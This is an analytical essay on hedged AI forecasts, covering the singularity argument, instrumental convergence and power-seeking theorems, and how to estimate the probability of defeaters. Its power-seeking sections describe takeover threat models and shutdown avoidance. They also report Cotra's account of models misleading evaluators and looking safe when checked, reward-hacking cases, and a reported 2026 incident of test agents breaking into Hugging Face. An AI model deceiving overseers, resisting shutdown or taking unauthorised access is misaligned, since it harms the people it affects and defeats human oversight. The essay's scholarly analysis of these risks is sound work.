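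The limited conclusion can even justify some precautions. Chalmers says that a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would warrant at least a hundred people thinking hard about it. If P(C | not D) is 0.95 for that century, P(C) stays above 1 per cent unless P(D) is nearly 0.99, so even someone who thinks war or politics will very probably intervene should want those hundred people at work. Showing that superintelligence is more likely than not is much harder. If defeaters block the outcome, P(D) would have to be below about 0.47, and the limited conclusion doesn't help establish that. Chalmers's remark that it is "far from obvious" that there will be defeaters is enough to rule out a P(D) close to 1. It supports taking the possibility seriously, as he recommends, but gives little help in deciding whether to expect superintelligence.

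### Knowing of no defeater

People often conclude that there will be no defeater merely because they know of none. A passenger who has heard of no delays may reasonably expect the train at six, because the railway usually announces delays and she would probably have heard of one. The lack of news is stronger evidence the more likely she was to hear of a delay.

The same holds for forecasts about AI. Suppose P(D), the probability that a defeater is coming, is 0.3, and an analyst looks for signs of one using a method that would detect half of all coming defeaters and never raises a false alarm. She finds nothing. The probability that a defeater is coming and she missed it is 0.15, and the probability that none is coming is 0.7, so her new P(D) should be 0.15 divided by 0.85, or about 0.18. If her method would have detected only one in ten, P(D) should fall only to about 0.28.

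Over decades, one in ten may be generous. A war in 2060 over a dispute that doesn't yet exist leaves no evidence today. "Absent *known* defeaters, expect AI++" might be a reasonable rule for planning, but Chalmers's conclusion assumes there will be no defeaters at all, which nobody can check today.

### Who has to argue for what

Defenders of a hedged premise may treat it as a presumption, so that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must produce the defeater. Chalmers instead puts a burden on both sides. He asks opponents to say where the case fails, whether through a structural obstacle, a failed correlation or a defeater, and he asks proponents to show that there will be no such obstacles *or defeaters*. Because he settles for the limited conclusion, he takes on only part of the proponents' task.

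In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) places the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving machines will go through a long period of accelerating growth until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before one considers the arguments for them, require extraordinary evidence. He thinks low credence in the hypothesis is appropriate until its advocates give strong evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) wrote "very low credence" and said that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. He keeps the second remark in the published version but adds that others may disagree.

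A dispute about the burden of proof is largely a dispute about which probability to start from. If evidence is twenty times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, someone who starts at 1 per cent should end up at about 17 per cent, and someone who starts at 30 per cent should end up at about 90 per cent. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and neither can get a neutral starting point by declaring that the other has the burden. The same is true of defeaters. It isn't sensible to set P(D), the probability that there is a defeater, at 0 by presuming there are none until someone proves otherwise, or at 1 by presuming the opposite.

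Thorstad does defend a low starting probability, on the grounds that fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteen-fold, and they kept doubling the capacity of their hardware only by using vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the problem itself gets harder no matter who works on it.

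Bottlenecks could slow progress further. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms also set limits.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

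These points differ in strength. The chip example supports both sides, since hardware kept doubling for four decades while ideas became harder to find. Continued progress depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and machines that do research could add a great deal of effort, at least until they hit one of Thorstad's bottlenecks. The evidence about linear gains depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitions, but it isn't obvious that ratings fit them better than odds do.

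Thorstad is most persuasive on the proportionality thesis. He points out that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easiest advances. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

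Nearly all of this bears on P(C | not D). Falling returns and bottlenecks in the design process are reasons to think that superintelligence might not arrive even in a peaceful, well-funded world, so the words "absent defeaters" don't answer them. (Thorstad's resource limits could count either as defeaters or as reasons to doubt the conclusion without defeaters, and a forecaster has to pick one.) But Thorstad is criticizing a more ambitious claim than Chalmers's third premise, which allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. Thorstad says most advocates assume growth faster than exponential, and in Bostrom's model intelligence increases a thousandfold in under 18 months. Over fifty years, a thousandfold increase requires growth of about 15 per cent a year. A hundredfold increase, which Chalmers suggests for illustration, requires less than 10 per cent. Sustaining either rate for half a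 century would still be remarkable, and the claim needs better support than the Turing example, but it is less extraordinary than Bostrom's and should start with a higher prior.

### How people read general claims

Even a careful author of a hedged premise has to consider how readers will interpret it. Psychologists have studied how people interpret generics, which are general statements such as "tigers are striped" that have no word like "all" or "most" and tolerate exceptions. In 2010 Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested whether people accept generics on weak evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. One group of participants read a generic about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Another group learned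 that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of lorches had purple feathers and said whether the generic was true.

The first group's estimates averaged about 95 per cent. In the second group, the average percentage at which people called the generic true was about 70, and some accepted it at 10 per cent. With "most lorches", the two averages were almost equal. Cella and colleagues found a similar gap in four further studies with 665 participants, and it was as large for statements about groups of people as for those about animals.

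If readers treat hedged forecasts in this way, one person may accept "AI leads to AI+" because it seems to hold in a fair share of the futures she can imagine, while another may take it to mean that AI+ is practically bound to follow. Suppose the probability of a defeater, P(D), is 0.3 and any defeater blocks the outcome. If the premise has a probability of 0.70 absent defeaters, the forecast is 0.49. A reader who takes that 0.70 to be 0.95 will get 0.665 instead.

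However, the original result is less certain than it looks. In *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal object to averaging all the percentages at which a person answers "true". By that method, even "at least one lorch has purple feathers" would seem to require about 50 per cent of lorches to have them, because people would accept the statement at all five levels. They instead asked one group for the *minimum* percentage that would make a statement true, and another group what percentage they would infer from it. In their first study, with 114 participants, the two groups' answers differed by around 10 points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically", but the gap for plain generics was too small to be statistically significant. In a second study, with statements about dangerous features ("Lorches have deadly red feathers"), the gap was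 significant for all five kinds of statement.

This is, if anything, more worrying for hedged premises, because hedged forecasts sound more like "usually" and "typically" than like bare generics, and replacing a generic with "usually" evidently doesn't stop listeners from overestimating how often a claim holds. Reuter and colleagues describe how the error could spread: experts make a statement when the evidence just meets their minimum, listeners infer a higher figure, and the gap widens as people pass the claim on.

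People may also accept a generic more readily when it describes a danger, which is relevant here because many forecasts about AI are warnings. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted generics about dangerous features more readily than neutral ones, but Reuter and colleagues saw no such trend. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three further experiments and found an effect, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size.

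None of these experiments used the words "absent defeaters", and claims about purple feathers are very different from claims about superintelligence, so the results may not carry over. But if one theory of the gap is right, the problem could be worse for AI. Tessler and Goodman, whose account Cella and colleagues discuss, propose that a generic leaves open how common the feature has to be, and that listeners assume it is very common unless they know something that suggests otherwise. Most people know enough about trains to allow for delays when someone says that the train gets in at six, but they know much less about what might stop a machine from designing a better machine, so they may not allow for it.

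## What does "by default" mean in claims that AI will seek power?

Many people who expect superintelligence also expect it to be dangerous, and their main reason is a thesis called instrumental convergence. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The thesis is that a few means serve nearly every end. A system for proving theorems and a system for running a factory would both do better with more money, more computing power and no interruptions, so both have a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. ("Reason" and "goal" describe how a system selects its actions here, and imply nothing about consciousness.)

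Writers on this subject nearly always hedge the prediction, but their hedges differ in how much safety work the prediction is supposed to survive.

### Five escape clauses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the thesis. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win while it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also break into other machines for extra computing power, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. He called such tendencies "drives" and at first said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, revised this slightly to say that systems will *act* on their drives unless something contradicts them. On the later wording, a drive can be present and have no effect, just as a floating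 balloon still has a tendency to fall.

Omohundro names two defeaters. One is to put concern for others into the system's utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes it tries to maximise. The other is a system of laws and enforcement like the one that keeps most human sociopaths from doing harm. He has much less faith in technical barriers because, he argues in the talk, a capable system with a reason to modify itself will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. People are already working on both defeaters. AI companies train their models to behave well, although nobody writes the resulting goals down as a formula, and governments have begun to legislate.

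Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limits the thesis to "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A defeater would therefore be a goal outside that range, or a situation in which gaining power isn't worthwhile. For example, an agent with reliable advisers may not need more knowledge of its own, and an agent that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold all the resources. Bostrom's strongest claims are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Even if it wanted only 32 paperclips, it could keep acquiring resources to check that it really had made 32, provided the checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. Bostrom thought designers might give an AI a goal outside the range "through deliberate effort", which developers are now making, but that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cared only about the digits of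 pi.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, make a claim about human survival that does not depend on AI having goals. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. Humans, unlike machines, need a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and foods, so most large changes to the planet would kill us. They conclude that prepotent AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable "absent any effort to render it safe". That condition does not hold today, because many people are making serious efforts to make AI safe. Critch and Krueger say that more and better effort would lower the risk, but that it is hard to know by how much without a rigorous theory of human safety.

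In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that their current approach, which trains one model on many tasks and rewards it according to human feedback, keeps working as models grow. The third is that they make only a "naive safety effort", working hard on everyday problems such as prejudiced speech but taking only the most obvious steps against a takeover. Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and naive effort to see what would happen without special precautions before asking which precautions would help, not because she believed them. A pause would be a defeater, and so would safety work aimed at preventing a takeover, if it succeeded. Some companies and independent researchers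 now do such work, so the assumption of naive effort no longer describes the whole industry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's prediction already takes into account almost everything anyone does today. In a passage Lawfare quotes from their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Ethics Unwrapped explains that they believe nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI's actions serve human interests. For them, better training of the current kind would not be a defeater. A defeater would require new techniques and a much deeper understanding, which some researchers are seeking by studying how models work inside. The word "remotely" weakens the prediction, though, because if a company built superintelligence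 in 2035 and everyone survived, a defender could always say that its methods were no longer remotely like those of 2025. To avoid the problem in the example of the runner Jones and his third Sunday in March, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say beforehand which changes in technique are big enough to count as a defeater.

### Trying and succeeding

Chalmers's defeaters are mostly separate from what his premises are about. Two people can agree that machines will be able to design better machines but disagree about the risk of nuclear war, and the two questions depend on different evidence. For power-seeking, the main defeater is successful alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. People who are worried about AI and people who aren't disagree mainly about whether alignment will succeed. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can fully accept the claim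 that "AI will seek power unless counteracted".

The effect of the hedge depends on whether the defeater is any attempt at alignment or only a successful one. Let C be the outcome that advanced AI seeks power over people, and let D be the defeater. If D is any attempt, P(D) is close to 1, because companies are already trying to align AI. Suppose a forecaster puts P(C | not D) at 0.95 and P(D) at 0.99. By the formula in the previous section, P(C) could then be anything from about 0.01 to nearly 1. It depends almost entirely on P(C | D), the chance that AI seeks power despite attempts to prevent it, and the hedged premise provides no estimate of that.

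If D is successful alignment, the premise is close to "AI will seek power unless somebody stops it from wanting to", which is nearly trivial. P(C) is then roughly the chance that alignment fails (1 minus P(D)), and the forecaster still has to estimate that chance without help from the premise.

Cotra's version avoids this problem better than the others because it specifies a level of effort. A critic can deny her claim by arguing that ordinary training with human feedback is enough to prevent a takeover, and evidence about such training counts for or against the claim. Omohundro's "unless counteracted" does not specify how much counteracting is needed.

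### What Turner's theorem counts

"By default" can also mean "for most goals". In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and criticises. The agent in their model moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, later rewards count for less, and the agent follows whichever course brings the greatest total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

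Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent already has it. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has more power if an agent there can expect to do well whatever its rewards turn out to be.

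Turner and colleagues compared pairs of states in which the options from one include a relabelled copy of all the options from the other. They proved that, across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, the state with more options has more power in at least as many shuffles as the other does. They also proved, under some further conditions, that moving towards more options is the best choice in at least as many shuffles as moving towards fewer. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so avoiding it is the best choice in most shuffles.

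In a simple invented example, an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. Its reward depends only on the state it ends up in, and the four possible end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and staying on is better in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on would be better in 99 per cent of the orders.

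The theorem counts ways of assigning rewards, but developers don't choose among these at random, so the count sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often trained agents will avoid shutdown. Suppose a company's training gives an agent the intended goal, with shutdown on request ranked highest, 95 per cent of the time, and one of the 24 orders at random the rest of the time. The agent will then avoid shutdown in 0.05 × 0.75 of cases, or a little under 4 per cent. If training instead favours avoiding shutdown, perhaps by rewarding agents that finish their tasks whatever else happens, the figure could be well over 75 per cent.

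Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same lesson from an argument by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future systems, so those goals may not be typical of possible goals. The claim that AI will seek power therefore depends on whether power serves the goals these systems will actually have. They add that some critics of instrumental convergence make the same mistake when they sample goals at random and find little convergence.

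Thorstad shows that the count also depends on how we divide the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small case above, splitting shutdown into ten harmless states makes thirteen end states, and shutting down is best in ten-thirteenths of the orders, or about 77 per cent. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value the ten states alike because they are much the same. That seems right, but then we can learn little from counting states until we know what the agent cares about.

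Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents will take resources from people. They extrapolated this from their results about shutdown.

### When power helps whatever the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, aims to defend what is right in the idea. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. At each point it has a set of strategies, each of which gives every outcome a particular probability. The wider the range of probabilities it can bring about, the more power it has. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he admits is a substantive assumption, and that its utilities are "randomly generated", meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent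 between all outcomes.

Suppose one position lets the agent do everything it could do from another position, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose the first position, but not certain to, because the extra possibilities may be useless to it. If the first position extends the possibilities in every direction, as extra money might by improving the odds of success at anything, the agent is certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent can usually get the same result by doing nothing.

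Tarsney grants that these conditions are very demanding, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. He therefore also compares positions by the range of probabilities they offer, ignoring which outcomes have which probabilities. If one position's range contains a copy of the other's with the outcomes relabelled, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, and strictly more likely if the copy lies inside the range without touching its boundary.

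No measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Tarsney proves this for any number of outcomes above two. Suppose there are four. Position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes (utility 1) and dreads the fourth (utility 0) has an expected utility of 1 in A and only 5/6 in B. An agent that values only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. Nobody can say which position offers more power in a useful sense without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

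The theory predicts more when near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is within reach. Such power is close to the best possible position for any agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney concludes that it will tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. For example, suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 to 1, and it expects 0.6 from cooperating with people, nearly 1 from taking over, and 0 from a failed attempt. Trying to take over then has higher expected utility than cooperating if the chance of success is above about 60 per cent. If the agent expects 0.95 from cooperating, the chance must be above about 95 per cent.

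This makes the escape clause much more definite. Good oversight is a defeater if it makes power-seeking unlikely to succeed. It is also a defeater if the agent already gets most of what it wants. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

Tarsney's argument leaves two gaps. First, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. In his example, each member of a group of very deferential friends has absolute power over the pizza order, because the others would accept whatever any one of them suggested. Agents that want different things and won't defer are more likely to come into conflict, but Tarsney doesn't prove when they will. Second, an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney argues that such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction if we know nothing about the agent's preferences.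 But developers are trying to make the aversion more likely through training, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if the agents succeeded. Bostrom's definition moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the word "implying". Thorstad objects that although money would help him achieve many of his goals, he would not rob a bank even if he could get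 away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks for it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

Thorstad then considers whether misaligned AI would be an exception. Slight misalignment isn't enough, since even a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would count. The system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. He grants that training can produce the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its job was to open chests. But these were very simple systems, and he argues that language models understand human morality well enough to avoid such mistakes. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it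 was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The best reply to Thorstad combines points from Cotra and Tarsney. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may be a stronger claim than the case for worry requires. Thorstad is criticising an argument by Joe Carlsmith, and one of its premises is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, which could be true even if most never did. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad can still fairly ask why we should expect any system to seek power in this way.

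Cotra offers an argument that doesn't rely on counting goals. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a model sometimes earns more reward by misleading them than by being honest. A model that understands how its training works can find these opportunities, and training will reinforce it for using them. It also learns to look safe whenever anyone is checking. Later, when many copies are running research that people can no longer follow, taking control may become the most reliable way to get reward, or whatever else the model has come to want. Punishing an early attempt might only teach it to be more patient. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a companion piece on Cold Takes, similarly argues that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

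If Cotra is right, GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of good values, because a model that had learned to say what evaluators like would also refuse to give people tumours. Understanding morality also doesn't guarantee caring about it. Thorstad leaves banks alone because he cares about fairness, and the alignment question is still whether training makes AI systems care in the same way.

Cotra's argument also has a weak point, since it assumes that training on reward produces a system that will go to great lengths for reward, or for some other end, once it is free to. Training might instead produce a jumble of habits, most of them decent because the model learned them from human writing. Thorstad thinks broader training will make dangerous generalisations rarer, and Cotra thinks greater capability will make them harder to see. Both are predictions about training, and the theorems can't settle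 which is right. Thorstad is therefore right that the formal results don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but that doesn't show the risk is small.

### What trained models have done

For a long time there was little evidence either way. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found many cases of systems exploiting flaws in the goals people had set them, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. She found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. In one experiment she reviewed, larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a wish to gain power and avoid shutdown. This is worrying because companies rely on human feedback training to make models safe, but the experiment measured the models' statements rather than their actions.

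In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra took part in an investigation of the agents' behaviour by Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator. The investigators found that the agents had developed a "universal cheat".

This is some evidence for Goal Pursuit. The agents took access that nobody had given them, and the cheating suggests that the access was a means to some other goal. The cheating also fits Cotra's account of training better than it fits the picture of an agent with random goals, since cheating can earn a reward without doing what people intended. It also weakens Thorstad's reply that known failures come mostly from very simple systems, since agents that can break into another company's computers can presumably also explain why doing so is wrong.

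It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because cheating is very different from wanting control over humanity. A test of hacking skills also encourages agents to hack unusually strongly.

The incident is most directly relevant to P(C | D), with D read as an attempt to prevent power-seeking. It shows that small-scale power-seeking can happen despite such an attempt, but not how often. For a takeover, this probability is still a matter of judgement, because agents would have far more to lose by failing and far more to gain by succeeding, and one episode in a test can't show how they would weigh the two.

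## How can the probability of a defeater be estimated?

To turn a hedged premise into a forecast, whether about superintelligence or about AI seeking power, a forecaster needs a value for P(D), the probability that a defeater occurs. Chalmers thought that considerations internal to AI could not rule defeaters out and that people would have to argue about their likelihood on other grounds, but he gave no estimate. The other grounds are a few historical counts and a good deal of judgement, so any estimate will be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options. Its example is the engineers who had no large trials to go on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*.

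### Listing the defeaters

A forecaster can start by listing everything that could stop the outcome, including a catch-all for anything else, and giving each item a probability. Suppose the forecaster gives 10 per cent to a war, 15 per cent to a ban, 5 per cent to a shortage of chips or money, and 5 per cent to the catch-all. If these are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.69, so P(D), the probability of at least one defeater, is about 0.31. Adding the four figures gives 0.35, which is too high because it counts futures with two defeaters twice.

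The catch-all category is the weak point. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments on it that the same three researchers published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, to show the reasons a car might not start. One group of 93 students saw six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh heading, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six causes missing. Everyone estimated how many starting failures out of 100 belonged under each heading.

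People moved only some of the failures from the deleted causes into "all other problems", whereas they would have moved all of them if they had noticed what was missing. The researchers then repeated the test on professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience, who did only a little better.

| Who saw the short tree | Causes left out | "All other problems" should have been | They said |
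|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 21.5 |

In a second study, people who saw a short tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. A forecaster with a short list of defeaters may therefore underestimate P(D) as a whole, as well as the catch-all. But the "should have been" column comes from the guesses of people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list in front of them but not that the longer list gives the right answer.

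Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. On this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and a description seems more likely the more support (roughly, evidence) it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)), where s is the support for each. If "a disaster stops AI" has a support of 2 and "no disaster stops AI" has 8, the judged probability of a disaster stopping AI is 0.20. The longer description "a war, a pandemic or some other disaster stops AI" might have a support of 4, which would raise the probability to 0.33 even though it covers the same events. Psychologists call this effect unpacking.

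Doctors, too, judge a general possibility more likely when it is unpacked into specific cases. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them judged two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and on average gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave these and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 per cent, although together they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31 per cent from the first group and 16 per cent from the second. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking also raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions in a study about travel.

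A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the probability of defeaters. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the figures should have added up to 100, but they came to 164. A forecaster who considers a war, a ban and a chip shortage separately could easily give each too high a probability.

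Unpacking a category into examples does not always raise its estimated probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old, hated some types of pets. Some students read that wording, while others read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all such questions, the average estimate was 56.2 per cent for the plain version, 57.3 for the version with a typical example and 44.6 for the version with an untypical one. The researchers think that people judge a category by its typical members, so an untypical example lowers their estimate. If so, "a runaway nanotechnology accident or some other disaster" could seem less likely than plain "disaster".

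These results suggest keeping the items on a list about equally broad and judging them side by side, much as Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to do. The list may still be incomplete. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an engineer who declares a fault tree complete is probably relying on having seen many fault trees for similar systems and learned what people tend to leave out. Nobody has comparable experience for judging whether a list of the things that stop civilisations from building superintelligence is complete.

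### Counting similar cases

Another method, which doesn't require a list, is to find a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand, and count how often the event happened. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, so 1 in 300 is a sensible starting estimate for a new dam, whatever its engineers think of the design.

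This works for dams because everyone agrees on what a dam is. Choosing what to count is harder for a world war that might stop AI. There have been two world wars in the 126 years since 1900, or about 1.6 per cent a year. A forecaster who thinks that nuclear weapons fundamentally changed the risk of world war should count only from 1945, which gives none in 81 years. Both choices are defensible, but they give very different probabilities of a world war over a century.

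Both may also be counting the wrong events. To estimate P(D), a forecaster has to count events that stopped research, and a list of catastrophes will include many that didn't. The Second World War, for example, sped up the development of electronic computers.

Estimates can differ widely even when no one disputes the underlying cases. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses retractions to estimate how often scientific papers contain serious errors. In one large medical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. But leading journals get more scrutiny than obscure ones, and a statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The highest of these figures is about 160 times the raw rate. Even that may be too low an estimate of serious errors, since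 many flawed papers are never retracted.

Counting past cases is also unreliable for disasters that would leave no survivors. Humanity has never died out, but any civilisation able to examine its past would find the same record, even if its survival had been extremely unlikely. Ord and colleagues report that, five years after an American particle collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that a safety argument for it had overlooked this effect.

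### Using a yearly rate

A defeater can strike at any time until the outcome arrives, so the length of the wait matters. If the chance of a defeater is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through t years without one is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times:

P(no defeater in t years) = (1 − r)^t.

| Chance of a defeater each year | No defeater in 10 years | In 50 years | In 200 years |
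|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

At 0.5 per cent a year, a defeater is unlikely in the next decade but more likely than not over the next two centuries. This is a problem for Chalmers's cautious time frame of centuries. Researchers have longer to succeed, but if they need that long, something is also more likely to stop them.

The relevant period is the time until the outcome would arrive if nothing stopped it. If human-level AI is three years away, as some company leaders think, a war in 2150 can't prevent it, even though 2150 falls within Chalmers's deadline. People who expect human-level AI soon should therefore have a lower P(D) than people who expect it late, if they agree about the yearly risk of a defeater.

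When the rate is uncertain, using its average gives the wrong probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per cent a year. The average rate, 0.5 per cent, gives a 37 per cent chance of no defeater in 200 years. But the two rates give chances of 82 and 16 per cent, which average 49 per cent. This figure is higher because each year without a defeater makes the low rate more likely to be the true one.

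A constant yearly rate also suits accidents and natural disasters much better than it suits defeaters that depend on human decisions. The danger of war rises and falls with politics. Governments had no reason to ban superintelligence in 1960, but they may have strong reasons just before somebody builds it.

### Defeaters nobody has thought of

Dividing the number of times an event has occurred by the number of trials gives a probability of zero if the event isn't in the record. That is absurd for world wars, even though none has occurred since 1945. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no world war in 81 years, the rule gives a 1/83 chance of one next year, or about 1.2 per cent. The rule follows from assuming that, before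 anyone looked at the record, every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

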